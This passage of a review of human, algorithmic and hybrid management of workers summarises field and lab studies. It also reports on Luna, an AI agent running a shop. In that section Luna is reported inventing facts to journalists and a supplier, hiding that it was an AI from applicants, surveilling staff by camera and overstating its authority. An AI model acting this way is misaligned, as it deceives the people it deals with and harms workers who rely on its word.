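Most of these critics still want a human involved. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and the Voice in the AI Response Report* (2024) calls for access to a person before a dismissal becomes final. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) would ban automated dismissal and require annual impact assessments and information for workers' representatives. California's union federation has sponsored a bill that would require human review before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone because of an automated decision. The critics disagree with supporters of hybrid management mainly about how much protection the human provides.

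The best reply to Green is probably that managers have soft information. Much of his evidence concerns people trying to improve on a prediction, often about a stranger, whereas the warehouse manager has the advantage of having heard the conveyor stop. Green doubts that people can reliably combine such knowledge with an algorithm's advice, since they give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. But he also cites an evaluation of a child welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He thinks some improvement is possible, for instance if people make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation.

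A firm can also reduce the risk that a manager is blamed for decisions she couldn't control by giving her time to investigate, access to the data and the power to suspend the program. It could make a named executive responsible for the choice of target. These measures cost money, and a firm that bought the software to spend less on managers may not want to pay for them.

Supporters of relying on human managers have no good answer to the objection that managers work for the employer. A manager whose bonus depends on a warehouse's output is a poor judge of whether its output target is fair. Supporters would do better to accept bargaining over targets and rules, and to rely on managers for cases the rules did not foresee. There would still be plenty to dispute about workplaces with no union, and about whether managers can handle the unforeseen cases well.

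### Questions that divide the three positions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much unfairness to accept in exchange for speed. Much of it, though, depends on facts:

- How much does it cost a firm to wait for a manager's decision about a worker?
- How often is the software wrong about workers, and do managers who override it correct more mistakes than they make?
- Do reviewers with enough time and authority reach their own judgement, or do they still sign what the software proposes?
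- Does having a human reviewer lead firms to keep software that they would otherwise fix or drop?
- Do workers' representatives find faults in a system that managers miss, and can they get them fixed?
- Do workers benefit enough from communication, support and leadership by a human manager to justify the expense?

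## Whether software can communicate with, support and lead workers

Suppose a new warehouse picker keeps sending out the wrong items and is thinking of quitting. His manager tells him that most people struggle in their first month, shows him a quicker way to check labels, and promises to move him to a quieter line on Monday. A current language model could write all of that, probably well. But he may not make fewer mistakes and stay as a result, because that depends on how he responds to the message. The promise is also useful only if whoever makes it has the authority to move him.

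Communicating with workers, supporting them and leading them are different things, though people who claim that algorithms can't do relational work tend to treat them as one. A program could write a kind message that has no effect, or coach people well but have no power to promise them anything.

### What a good manager is worth

Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton (2015), in *The Value of Bosses*, used four years of daily records from a large service company, covering about 24,000 workers and 1,900 bosses. The workers did routine jobs in which a computer recorded how much each of them got through. They changed bosses often, so the economists could compare the same person's output under different bosses. In simplified form, they estimated

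y = a + b + x + ε

where y is a worker's output on a given day, a is what that worker usually produces, b is what the current boss adds, x covers recorded factors such as experience, and ε is everything else.

Replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by more than adding a worker to a team of nine would, or more than 11%. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave. Lazear and colleagues attributed much of the effect to teaching. They also estimated that the average boss was about 1.75 times as productive as the average worker, but that estimate needs an extra assumption. The records only allow comparisons between bosses, because every team had one.

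This company's computers already counted everyone's output, but who the boss was still mattered a good deal, so bosses evidently contributed something beyond measurement.

Mitchell Hoffman and Steven Tadelis (2021) looked more directly at relational work in *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*. A large technology firm had asked its employees to rate their managers on qualities such as coaching, clear expectations and trustworthiness. Staff turnover was about 60% lower under managers at the 90th percentile of these ratings than under those at the 10th.

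Hoffman and Tadelis also examined new recruits and workers who switched managers, because good managers might have been given happier teams. The link between managers' people skills and lower turnover held up. However, better people skills did not consistently improve most of the other outcomes the firm recorded, which fits poorly with the expectation that a supportive manager raises output across the board. In this firm, at least, the clearest benefit was lower turnover.

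Neither study compared a manager with software, but they indicate roughly what software would have to achieve. They also suggest judging it by output and turnover rather than by how well it writes.

### Coaching

If much of a manager's value comes from teaching, coaching is a natural place to try software. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports randomised experiments with a program that analysed agents' sales calls and gave them feedback. Its advantage over human managers was greatest for middle-ranked agents. The weakest agents got more feedback than they could absorb, and the best ones disliked being coached by a program.

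In a second experiment, the researchers reduced the feedback, and the weakest agents improved. In a third, they combined the program's analysis with a human manager's interpersonal skills, which worked better than either the program or the managers alone.

The experiments were good evidence for hybrid management in 2021, but the coach predates today's conversational models. A current model can offer one suggestion, ask the agent to try it on the next call, and explain it differently if it doesn't help. A simple redesign during the study had already reduced one of the two problems. The best agents' dislike of the program may last longer, because it was about who gave the advice. The experiments also measured coaching on a narrow skill with a quick result. Helping someone decide whether to apply for promotion takes longer, and it is harder to tell whether the advice was good.

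### Job interviews

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) tested live conversation on a much larger scale in *Voice AI in Firms*. A recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

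The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that they would do worse. In the transcripts, the AI interviewer drew out more information relevant to hiring, which helps explain the results. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI.

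The retention figure is a share of all applicants, not of those who started work. Dividing 1.17 by 1.18 gives about 0.99, so people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to last 30 days as those who started after a human interview. The higher retention figure therefore reflects a larger number of suitable people found through AI interviews.

Interviews are also unusually easy to automate because they are short, cover much the same questions each time, and involve two sides with no history with each other. A supervisor settling a quarrel between two pickers, by contrast, has to deal with people who remember what she did about the last one. Still, this result is evidence against the claim that software cannot conduct a sensitive conversation with a worker.

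The software handled the communication, and people made the decision. Supporters of hybrid management usually propose roughly the reverse, leaving calculation to software and communication to people.

### Leadership

The evidence on leadership is less direct. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Ben Weidmann, Yixian Xu and David Deming (2025) had people lead both teams of AI agents and teams of humans through a set of problems. The researchers repeatedly assigned leaders to new human teams at random to estimate how much each leader improved a team's results. Leaders' scores with the AI teams had a correlation of 0.81 with their estimated effect on human teams, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

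The experiment shows that AI agents can respond to a human leader realistically enough to help measure leadership. A firm could use such a test to choose its managers, which would make human managers more valuable. The experiment cannot show that software leads people well, because the AI agents were only followers.

One finding hints that software might be able to lead people. The successful leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and took turns in conversation more often, and a program can do both. But the followers were taking part in an experiment, and their leader had no say over anyone's shifts or pay. Leading people at work also includes refusing requests from workers who will have to ask the same person again.

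### An AI agent in charge of a shop

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails and placing orders, as well as answer questions. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop with human staff. The company gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The result was Andon Market, a boutique selling things like candles, books and board games.

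Luna wrote the job advertisement, interviewed around 20 people by video call with its camera off, and hired two, according to NBC News Clone's *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, an unofficial copy of an April 2026 NBC News report. It did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted only five to 15 minutes and that Luna did most of the talking. The interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, by contrast, succeeded by getting applicants to talk. A company had set up that system for one task, while Luna was running an entire shop.

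Luna handled scheduling badly from the start. RetailWire, citing Business Insider, writes that it failed to schedule any staff for opening day. Before the opening, Luna had booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and only then asked Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, to be there.

Luna told people some things that were false. In a phone call with NBC, it said it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the shop, which did not sell tea. Minutes later, Luna admitted by email to "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". The voice system ran on a faster, cheaper model than the rest of Luna, and Andon Labs stopped using it to communicate with the agent. But Luna also claimed in writing to have signed the lease, which a human had to do, and it offered to visit an art supplier's studio despite having no body.

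These statements went to journalists and a supplier, not to staff, but they still matter for relational work because a picker who asks whether his shift has changed needs to be able to believe the answer. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, counts both the false statements and Luna's monitoring of staff as direct harms. Luna could examine still images from a security camera, and after seeing an employee on the phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the handbook's rules on phone use. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said this felt "dystopian".

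Luna was strict in that case but extremely lenient in most others. Huxiu's article *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* ("I really want AI to replace my boss, immediately, right now", 2026) reports that Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for the same company, approved all 26 requests for leave they received between them. Mona also offered one barista more pay than he or she had asked for, and agreed to raises for others before they had started work.

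One shop employee asked for the next day off for a friend's graduation. Luna asked the other staff, but nobody could cover. The employee then suggested not taking the day off. Luna insisted that the employee take it, and the shop closed for the day.

A human manager might also have allowed the closure for a valued employee, accepting the lost sales in return for some goodwill. It is less clear what an agent gains by approving every request, since a favour that everyone receives automatically may not feel like one. The reports do not include the staff's views.

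### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI boss, had decided to dismiss an employee. To the company's knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to an Andon Labs blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

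The Japanese site TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, gives the fullest account. Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the employee. Luna formally recorded only six of the employee's 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. On one of the 17 days, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

There were other problems besides lateness. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended.

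Luna's advice changed each time a person at Andon Labs stepped in:

| What Andon Labs staff told Luna | What Luna did |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Let most of the lateness pass |
| To search its memory for the handbook, and consider whether the employee was the right fit | Found the rules and proposed a caution |
| That formal discussions, including a written warning, had already taken place | Went through the whole record and recommended dismissal |

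TechFeed describes the caution as verbal, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls it a formal warning. Luna proposed dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

A more troubling disagreement concerns the earlier warnings. Stan (2026) writes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that for months Luna had "issued progressive warnings" and arranged extra training, but Huxiu and TechFeed report that 27 late arrivals led to no formal warning. The accounts may cover different periods, or Andon Labs staff may have given the warnings themselves. The disagreement matters because learning of a written warning led Luna to move from a caution to dismissal, and an employee who had never received one would have a fair complaint.

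It is also hard to say whose decision this was. Andon Labs did not order Luna to fire anyone, but it chose when to ask whether someone "is really the right fit", a question that invites the answer no. Although Luna had formal authority over staffing, subject to review, much of the real authority seems to have stayed with the people who knew about the lateness and decided that something should happen.

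Andon Labs then replayed the case three times on each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time. The more capable models did so more consistently, although one recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. In a later test, the older GPT-4o, which critics had faulted for agreeing too readily with users, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. Three runs per model is so few that a model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would still do so in all three runs about a third of the time. A model that answers firmly when somebody raises the problem may also never raise it unprompted, which was Luna's main failing.

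The search for a replacement went much the same way. One applicant had a disorderly work history and had missed the first interview. Luna recommended hiring this person anyway, and so did the models in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's conduct, the models in 18 of the 21 replays recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference, so the applicant did not get the job.

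Petersson said a human boss would have fired the late employee much sooner. That is probably true, but Luna was slow because it lost track of a rule and did not act without prompting. Its ability to talk to people had little to do with the delay. Luna was courteous and, by Huxiu's account, considerate. When an employee's absence delayed opening by an hour and a half, it told the employee not to worry and to stay safe. A time clock that alerts somebody after three late arrivals would have caught the lateness in the first month, and such clocks existed long before AI agents. A firm could quite easily connect one to an agent like Luna.

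AI agents sometimes make poor decisions because they don't understand the workplace. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona, an AI agent, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually put Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. A manager who had spent one morning behind the counter would have known there was no stove and given the staff less reason for ridicule.

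### What one shop can show

The single case of Andon Market is enough to show that an AI agent can hire people, set their shifts and recommend firing one of them, and that particular failures can happen in a real workplace. It cannot show how often those failures would happen elsewhere, because the agent, Luna, began with only two employees and there was no similar shop with a human manager to compare.

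Andon Labs ran the experiment and supplied most of the information about it, and it benefits from the attention. Barmann describes the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the company, though he thinks it could still be a sign of what is coming. The staff legally worked for Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay, and knew they were part of an experiment. Employees may take more liberties with a boss that everyone is treating as a test.

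The shop was not making money in August, and in September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a visitor's account that described it as having no customers and losing money fast. This is weak evidence about how well Luna manages people, because Luna also chose the stock and set the prices, and a shop whose products nobody wants can lose money even if its staff are well led.

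The model behind Luna changed during the experiment. When the shop opened, it was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's report on the dismissal names the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, though Stan still gives Sonnet 4.6. By December, a photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed the shop's tablet labelled Claude Fable 5.2. Luna's mistakes in April are therefore a poor guide to what an AI manager can do now, and it would be rash to treat any of them as a permanent limit.

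More capable AI managers could be harsher on workers. Petersson warned in The Star that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". Andon Market's AI boss almost never refused its staff anything. A more capable one with the same instruction to make a profit might have noticed the lateness at once, but it might also have refused the day off for the graduation.

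A chain with a few hundred similar shops could test this properly by assigning AI managers to some of them at random, letting those managers make the same kinds of decisions as the human managers, and comparing sales and staff turnover after a year. Lazear and colleagues needed thousands of workers and several years of records to measure the difference between one human boss and another, so a single shop was unlikely to show how an AI manager compares with a human one.

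### Who can keep a promise

One Andon Market employee was saving for a car and asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few concerned questions and approved it. Andon Labs then made Luna withdraw the approval, and the employee, who had counted on the money, learned that Luna's agreement was not final. Huxiu reports that the schedule would have broken local labour law, while TechFeed says only that California may require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day.

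An agent's authority to make binding decisions comes from the employer, so greater skill with words would not have helped. When Luna granted the day off for the graduation, Andon Labs chose to let the decision stand, even though it closed the shop, but did not let the other decision take effect. The company could authorise a future agent to settle shifts and pay within fixed limits, and promise to honour whatever the agent agreed. Employees could then rely on the agent's word within those limits, much as they rely on a payroll system to pay them.

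Fortune (2026) reports that when the company launched the shop, it stated, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now."

Luna's own descriptions of its authority did not make that line much clearer. It told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs who "help with certain things". A post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, lists staff schedules among the decisions Luna makes, mostly without human input, and says Luna asks the board when it runs into constraints. An employee reading this would reasonably have thought that Luna could approve a month of shifts.

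Human managers can be in the same position. The manager who promised the new picker a quieter line has to be able to keep him there. If the scheduling program moves him back and she cannot stop it, he has as little reason to believe her next promise as the employee with the car had to believe Luna's.

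## How workers respond to software, human and mixed management

Suppose a warehouse picker gets a correct warning for sending out too many wrong items, and the wording is the same whether it comes from the software or his manager. If he tries harder or is readier to help a new colleague when the warning comes from his manager, she is useful to the firm even if she never changes one of the software's decisions. If he reacts the same way to both, the case for keeping her must depend on what she knows and decides.

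It is hard to test how workers respond to being managed by software rather than a person, because the two usually treat workers differently. Warehouse pickers may prefer a human manager only because she gives them better shifts. The most useful experiments therefore keep the way workers are treated the same, or at least record how it changed.

### Adding a person to the software

*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) comes closest to testing hybrid management as a whole. Its controlled experiment about digital labour platforms compares a human manager, an algorithm, and an algorithm with human oversight, and measures decision quality and workers' trust.

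Their preliminary findings indicate that adding human oversight to an algorithm can improve decisions and increase trust, though it may do neither under some conditions. The comparison is with software alone, so the findings do not establish that hybrid management is better than an ordinary human manager. If oversight did improve the decisions, workers may have trusted the arrangement for that reason, with the presence of a person adding little.

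### The same feedback under two names

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated the effect of the feedback workers received from the effect of whom they thought it came from. They analysed a month-long experiment at a large financial services company, whose staff phoned customers to collect overdue payments. The company randomly assigned 265 recent recruits to four groups. Every day each recruit got an email that listed mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. Either an AI system or one of six experienced managers wrote the feedback. The email named either the AI system or a manager as its source, regardless of which had written it, so about half of the recruits were misled.

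The table gives the average amount each recruit collected per day, in local currency.

| | Email named the AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrote the feedback** | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| **A manager wrote the feedback** | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Recruits who got the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more on average than those who got a manager's. Both kinds of feedback covered five calls per recruit per day, but the AI pointed out about 24 mistakes per email and the managers about 11. Recruits who believed the feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, regardless of which had written it.

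A firm that tells its staff the truth about who wrote their feedback can only choose between the top left and bottom right of the table. Between those two, AI feedback still does better, but by about 7%, roughly half its advantage when staff are told the same source in both cases. The best result, in the top right, came from telling staff that a human had written the AI's feedback.

The name on the feedback also affected how much recruits learned. By the fourth week, recruits who thought a manager had written the AI's feedback had stopped making about 18 of the mistakes found in their first week, compared with about 14 for those who knew it came from the AI. In a survey afterwards, recruits whose emails named the AI trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI, though the evidence was much clearer for the worry than for the lower trust.

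Tong and colleagues treat this worry as a bias, because the company was using the AI to help its staff rather than replace them. But they also cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering AI systems to replace agents, so the recruits' fear seems fairly reasonable. A believable promise about jobs might reduce that fear at least as well as a human manager could.

The 5.4% loss came from the newest recruits. Among those with four months or more at the company, Tong and colleagues found no detectable effect of telling workers that their feedback came from AI. They suggest that firms use AI feedback for experienced staff and leave novices to human managers. However, the most experienced person in the study had been there only seven months, and splitting 265 people into four groups by length of service leaves few in each.

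They also recommend having managers pass on the AI's feedback, a form of hybrid management, but the experiment only partly supports this. The manager named in the top right of the table had not written the feedback or discussed it with anyone. An honest version would tell staff that a manager had used AI to prepare the comments, and no group was told this. The six managers also had no say over promotion or dismissal, so the results apply to advice, not decision authority.

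### Demands from a person

People may resent a demand more when it comes from a manager who could have chosen not to make it. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, tested this online with 244 workers, nearly all students in Vienna. In each 90-second round, workers earned a small sum for every on-screen slider they dragged to its exact midpoint, up to 50 sliders. In some rounds they earned nothing unless they reached a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on their group. Each worker was paired with another participant who profited from the worker's output. Either that participant or an algorithm acting on their behalf decided whether to impose the minimum.

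Workers performed better when a person imposed the minimum, but not when the algorithm did. Afterwards, each worker could send some money to the same person. The experimenters tripled whatever the worker sent, and the recipient could return some or none of it. Workers whose partner had chosen to control them were less likely to send anything.

So human control got more work out of people but reduced their trust somewhat. The likely reason is that a person who imposes a minimum shows distrust, whereas a program does not. The comparison is imperfect because people chose when to impose the minimum while the algorithm in effect chose at random, although both imposed it in roughly half of the rounds. A laboratory experiment by Strobel (2025), summarised by Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, also found more effort when a human manager set the threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did, but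 its participants only stated how much effort they would make and did no actual work.

This experiment and the study by Tong and colleagues measured different kinds of trust. Recruits at the call centre rated the quality of the feedback, while the students decided whether to entrust money to another person. A picker could easily think his manager gives sound advice and still not want to depend on her goodwill.

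### Lower pay with fewer objections

If workers react less strongly to software, they may also tolerate worse treatment from it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace in the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 players as workers. Each had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, a task with several steps that players can approach in different ways. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

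The researchers compared a human manager with two AI managers. One AI followed human-defined rules based on how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe. The other had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos. In a fourth group, a human manager received the rule-based AI's recommendation before deciding, as in hybrid management.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Share of ratings that were "advanced" | Fairness and motivation, compared with the human manager |
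|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 46% | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | 31% | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | 1% | No clear difference |
| AI trained on video ratings | 11 cents | 1% | Both lower |

Workers with a human manager felt unfairly treated when the manager rated their skill lower than they did themselves. This reaction was much weaker under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see disrespect in an impersonal system, and warn of "silent exploitation". When a human gave the ratings with the AI's advice, workers' sense of fairness again depended on how well they had expected to do.

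This result gives workers a reason to want a human manager, one that has little to do with her judgement. Workers' anger at a boss helps restrain employers, and workers need a person to be angry with. An employer might see the same result as a reason not to have a human manager.

The experiment is weaker evidence about pay than its title implies. The rule-based AI cut the bonus by about 40%, but every participant also got a $7.80 fee for taking part. Over three rounds, the average worker lost about 33 cents out of roughly $8.70, or 4%, which many people would accept whoever was responsible. Workers did react to the harsher AI, so there are limits to what they will accept, though that AI differed from the other in its method as well as its severity. A difference may still exist where the study found "no clear difference". Fairness ratings were lower under the advised human than under the unadvised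 one, and the gap only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers had also prevented managers and workers from communicating, to make the human and AI groups comparable. The human managers therefore could not explain a rating or encourage anyone. Supporters of hybrid management want human managers mostly for this kind of relational work.

### Helping colleagues

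Measures of output and pay leave out much of what a firm gets from its workers. In *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), an article from TUM School of Management, Armin Granulo and three other researchers describe paying about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of the workers, and a person guided and evaluated the other half. The researchers then asked the workers to offer others advice on writing good slogans.

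People managed by the algorithm offered about 20% less advice, and their advice was of lower quality, but their slogans were about as good as everyone else's. A firm that judged the two arrangements by the slogans alone would have concluded that the algorithm did no harm. Similarly, a warehouse picker might still collect 100 items an hour but no longer show new recruits how to read the labels.

Granulo and colleagues first noticed the pattern in a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics. It was weaker there among people who had regular social contact with their colleagues, which suggests that a shared break room might protect helpfulness as much as a human manager would.

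In another study by the same researchers, participants read about a workplace in which a manager either worked alone or used an algorithm. They reported less willingness to help others when the algorithm contributed to performance evaluation, even though a human manager did the evaluating, but not when it contributed to scheduling. This study deserves less weight than the slogan experiment because participants were reacting to an imagined workplace. But if the result holds in practice, giving a manager the final say would not be enough to prevent the effect. A firm that wants its staff to help each other should keep algorithms out of evaluation, or at least involve workers in deciding how it uses them, which is what the researchers recommend.

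### Status, empathy and fairness

Being managed by software may also feel like a demotion. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), summarises work by Jago and colleagues (2024), who found across five studies that people felt they had lower social status under an algorithmic manager than under a human one, because they took algorithmic management as a sign that their work was simple. They also reported more negative emotions. In some of the studies, participants interacted live with a manager based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which gave them instructions and feedback.

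GPT-3 was far clumsier in conversation than current models, so part of the irritation may have been with the conversation itself. Better software is less likely to remove the sense of lower status, which comes from what the employer's choice implies about the job. That sense could still fade if firms put AI managers in charge of lawyers and engineers too, because having one would no longer suggest that a job is simple.

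In other studies from the same review, people rated identical supportive messages as less empathetic when they were labeled as written by AI. If the picker knows who wrote the message, he may therefore find less comfort in one from a model than in one from a tired manager, even if the model's message is kinder.

Workers seem to like software's impersonality for some tasks. In a warehouse, for example, a worker may suspect that a supervisor saves the easy jobs for friends. Tong and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues showed AI could assign warehouse tasks in a way that made workers more efficient. Dong and colleagues, introducing the Minecraft experiment, list the warehouse study among several in which productivity rose because workers valued an algorithm's consistency and impartiality, especially if they expected a human manager to be biased.

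This fits reasonably well with the finding that people became less helpful when algorithms evaluated them, but not when algorithms planned schedules. A program that hands out picking lists doesn't evaluate the pickers, and it removes a common cause of resentment. Both findings suggest letting software allocate work but being much more careful about letting it judge workers.

### Disapproval without a change in behaviour

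People object to AI managers more strongly in theory than in many experiments. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 people in the United Kingdom and found that 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. About half as many objected to AI as an assistant (34.5%) or a co-worker (29.6%). Those who rejected AI managers tended to worry about losing autonomy, having no way to appeal and being disrespected. Doubts about the AI's competence mattered much less.

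The researchers then hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to complete a 100-question personality test. They told the workers that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the result. People generally doubt that software can make this kind of judgement. The algorithm and the researcher applied the same criteria, so only the source of the judgement differed.

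Having an algorithm rather than a researcher in charge made no detectable difference. About 64% of workers in each group took the test seriously, and the groups reported similar motivation. The next day, 74% of those under the algorithm and 70% of those under the researcher came back for their results. The researchers deliberately gave half of them the wrong verdict. Workers who had taken the test seriously and lost their bonus this way thought it equally unfair whether the algorithm or the researcher was responsible. The reaction in Minecraft was more muted, perhaps because a rating of "intermediate" is debatable, while refusing someone a bonus they have earned is plainly wrong.

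The survey respondents and the workers were different people, mostly in different countries, so these results don't show that people changed their minds after trying an AI manager. The survey also asked about replacing managers, while the experiment replaced only one judgement about one questionnaire.

Still, the gap has several plausible explanations. People are poor at predicting their feelings and tend to underestimate how quickly they will adapt. Most have never had an AI manager, so they rely on news reports, many of them about Amazon's warehouses. When asked how they would feel after months under an AI manager, they may answer the easier question of whether they want to switch now. In one pair of studies that Dong and colleagues cite, people expected AI job interviews to be less fair than human ones, but those who went through a simulated interview rated the two about equally fair.

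Research on people who already work under algorithms can overstate their satisfaction. Employees who fear for their jobs may tell a researcher they are satisfied because they suspect their employer will see the answer.

Behaviour is also a poor measure of consent. People who disapprove of an arrangement can still work hard under it because they need the money. The 66% may be expressing a view about how employers should treat people, and equal effort on a personality test does not refute that view.

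### What employees expect from an AI boss

More recent polling is somewhat more favourable to AI managers. In *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them more productive*, Cawley (2026) reported in September on a survey of 600 full-time employees in the United Kingdom, commissioned by Careerminds UK. According to Workplace Insight's *Third of people think AI would do a better job than their human manager*, 36.7% thought that replacing their line manager with AI would make them more productive, 25.5% thought it would make them less productive, and 37.8% expected no difference.

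When asked who should give them feedback on their performance, 74.2% of respondents chose their line manager and 14.2% chose AI. Many of those who expected to get more done under an AI boss apparently still wanted feedback from a person. This preference matches the division of labour in hybrid management. In the call-centre experiment, however, AI feedback improved performance even when staff knew it came from AI, so the feedback people prefer may not be what helps them most.

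Opinions varied greatly with rank and age. Among directors and more senior staff, 64% expected an AI manager to make them more productive, compared with 26.2% of entry-level employees. Half of those aged 25 to 34 expected a gain, but only 14.4% of those aged 55 to 64 did. The difference by rank matters because directors usually decide whether to buy the software, while junior staff are more likely to work under it. The two groups may also have different software in mind, such as an assistant that manages a director's diary or a system that times a warehouse picker's toilet breaks.

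The results do not show that opinion has become more favorable since the 2024 survey, because that survey asked about approval rather than expected productivity. A person can expect to be more productive under an AI boss and dislike the idea for that reason. Respondents were also predicting an experience that most of them had probably never had.

### From forty minutes to several years

The Minecraft and slider experiments each lasted about 40 minutes. The personality test took about 15 minutes, with a short return visit the next day, and even the call-centre study ended after a month. Such experiments are good at measuring first reactions to a label. They may also closely resemble some gig work, since crowdworkers regularly do short tasks for strangers and rarely meet a manager.

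The experiments are a much less reliable guide to a permanent job. Outside the call centre, participants had no prospect of promotion and mostly had no colleagues to complain to. None of the experiments lasted long enough for anyone to have a bad year and leave for a better boss. This matters because, in the technology firm that Hoffman and Tadelis studied, managers' people-management skills had their clearest effect on turnover. At Andon Market, people worked for an AI manager for months, but there were only a few of them.

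Longer studies might find smaller or larger effects. Some effects may fade as people get used to an AI manager. The smaller effect on longer-serving call-centre staff is not evidence of this, because nobody there had received feedback from an AI system before the experiment. Tong and colleagues think these staff were less affected because they had more contacts and support within the company. Other effects could grow. A small drop in helpfulness might do little harm in a week, but over a year it could leave new recruits without anyone used to teaching them.

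Evidence from people in real jobs is longer-term but harder to interpret. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. These found no consistent improvement in performance from automated monitoring but did find an effect on stress. If stress builds up over months, a 40-minute task will understate it. However, the meta-analyses examine monitoring and do not isolate what a human manager adds.

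For *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues surveyed 464 gig workers in India who delivered food or parcels or drove passengers. They asked about supportive practices, such as training and fair pay, and about how tightly algorithms controlled the work. Supportive practices were associated with greater wellbeing at every level of control. Their link to performance was weakest when control was moderate and stronger when it was light or strict.

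The researchers suggest that workers do well with freedom or with clear rules, and badly when a system restricts them in ways they can't understand. If so, a half-automated workplace could be harder on people than a fully automated one, unless somebody explains how it works. But the survey questions mainly measured how strict the control was, not how clear, so this explanation is partly a guess. The researchers also surveyed workers only once, and workers who perform well may simply end up on better-run platforms.

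The main gap in the evidence is that none of the participants in these experiments had an existing relationship with the person who managed them. A picker who has worked for the same manager for three years remembers the Friday she gave him off and the time she blamed him for somebody else's mistake.

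## Whether human overrides make decisions better

A manager can know her pickers well and still make the software's decisions about them worse. To improve on the software, she has to tell its wrong recommendations from its right ones, and how well she must do this depends on how often it is wrong. The condition given earlier for review to reduce mistakes was

pc > (1 − p)f

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right recommendations that she wrongly reverses.

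### A thousand dismissal flags

Suppose a warehouse chain uses a program to flag workers for dismissal. Of 1,000 flags, 900 are right, meaning a fair manager who knew all the facts would also dismiss the worker. The other 100 are wrong, so p is 10%. The table compares two reviewers who each check all 1,000 flags and catch 60 of the 100 mistakes.

| | Careful reviewer | Hasty reviewer |
|---|---|---|
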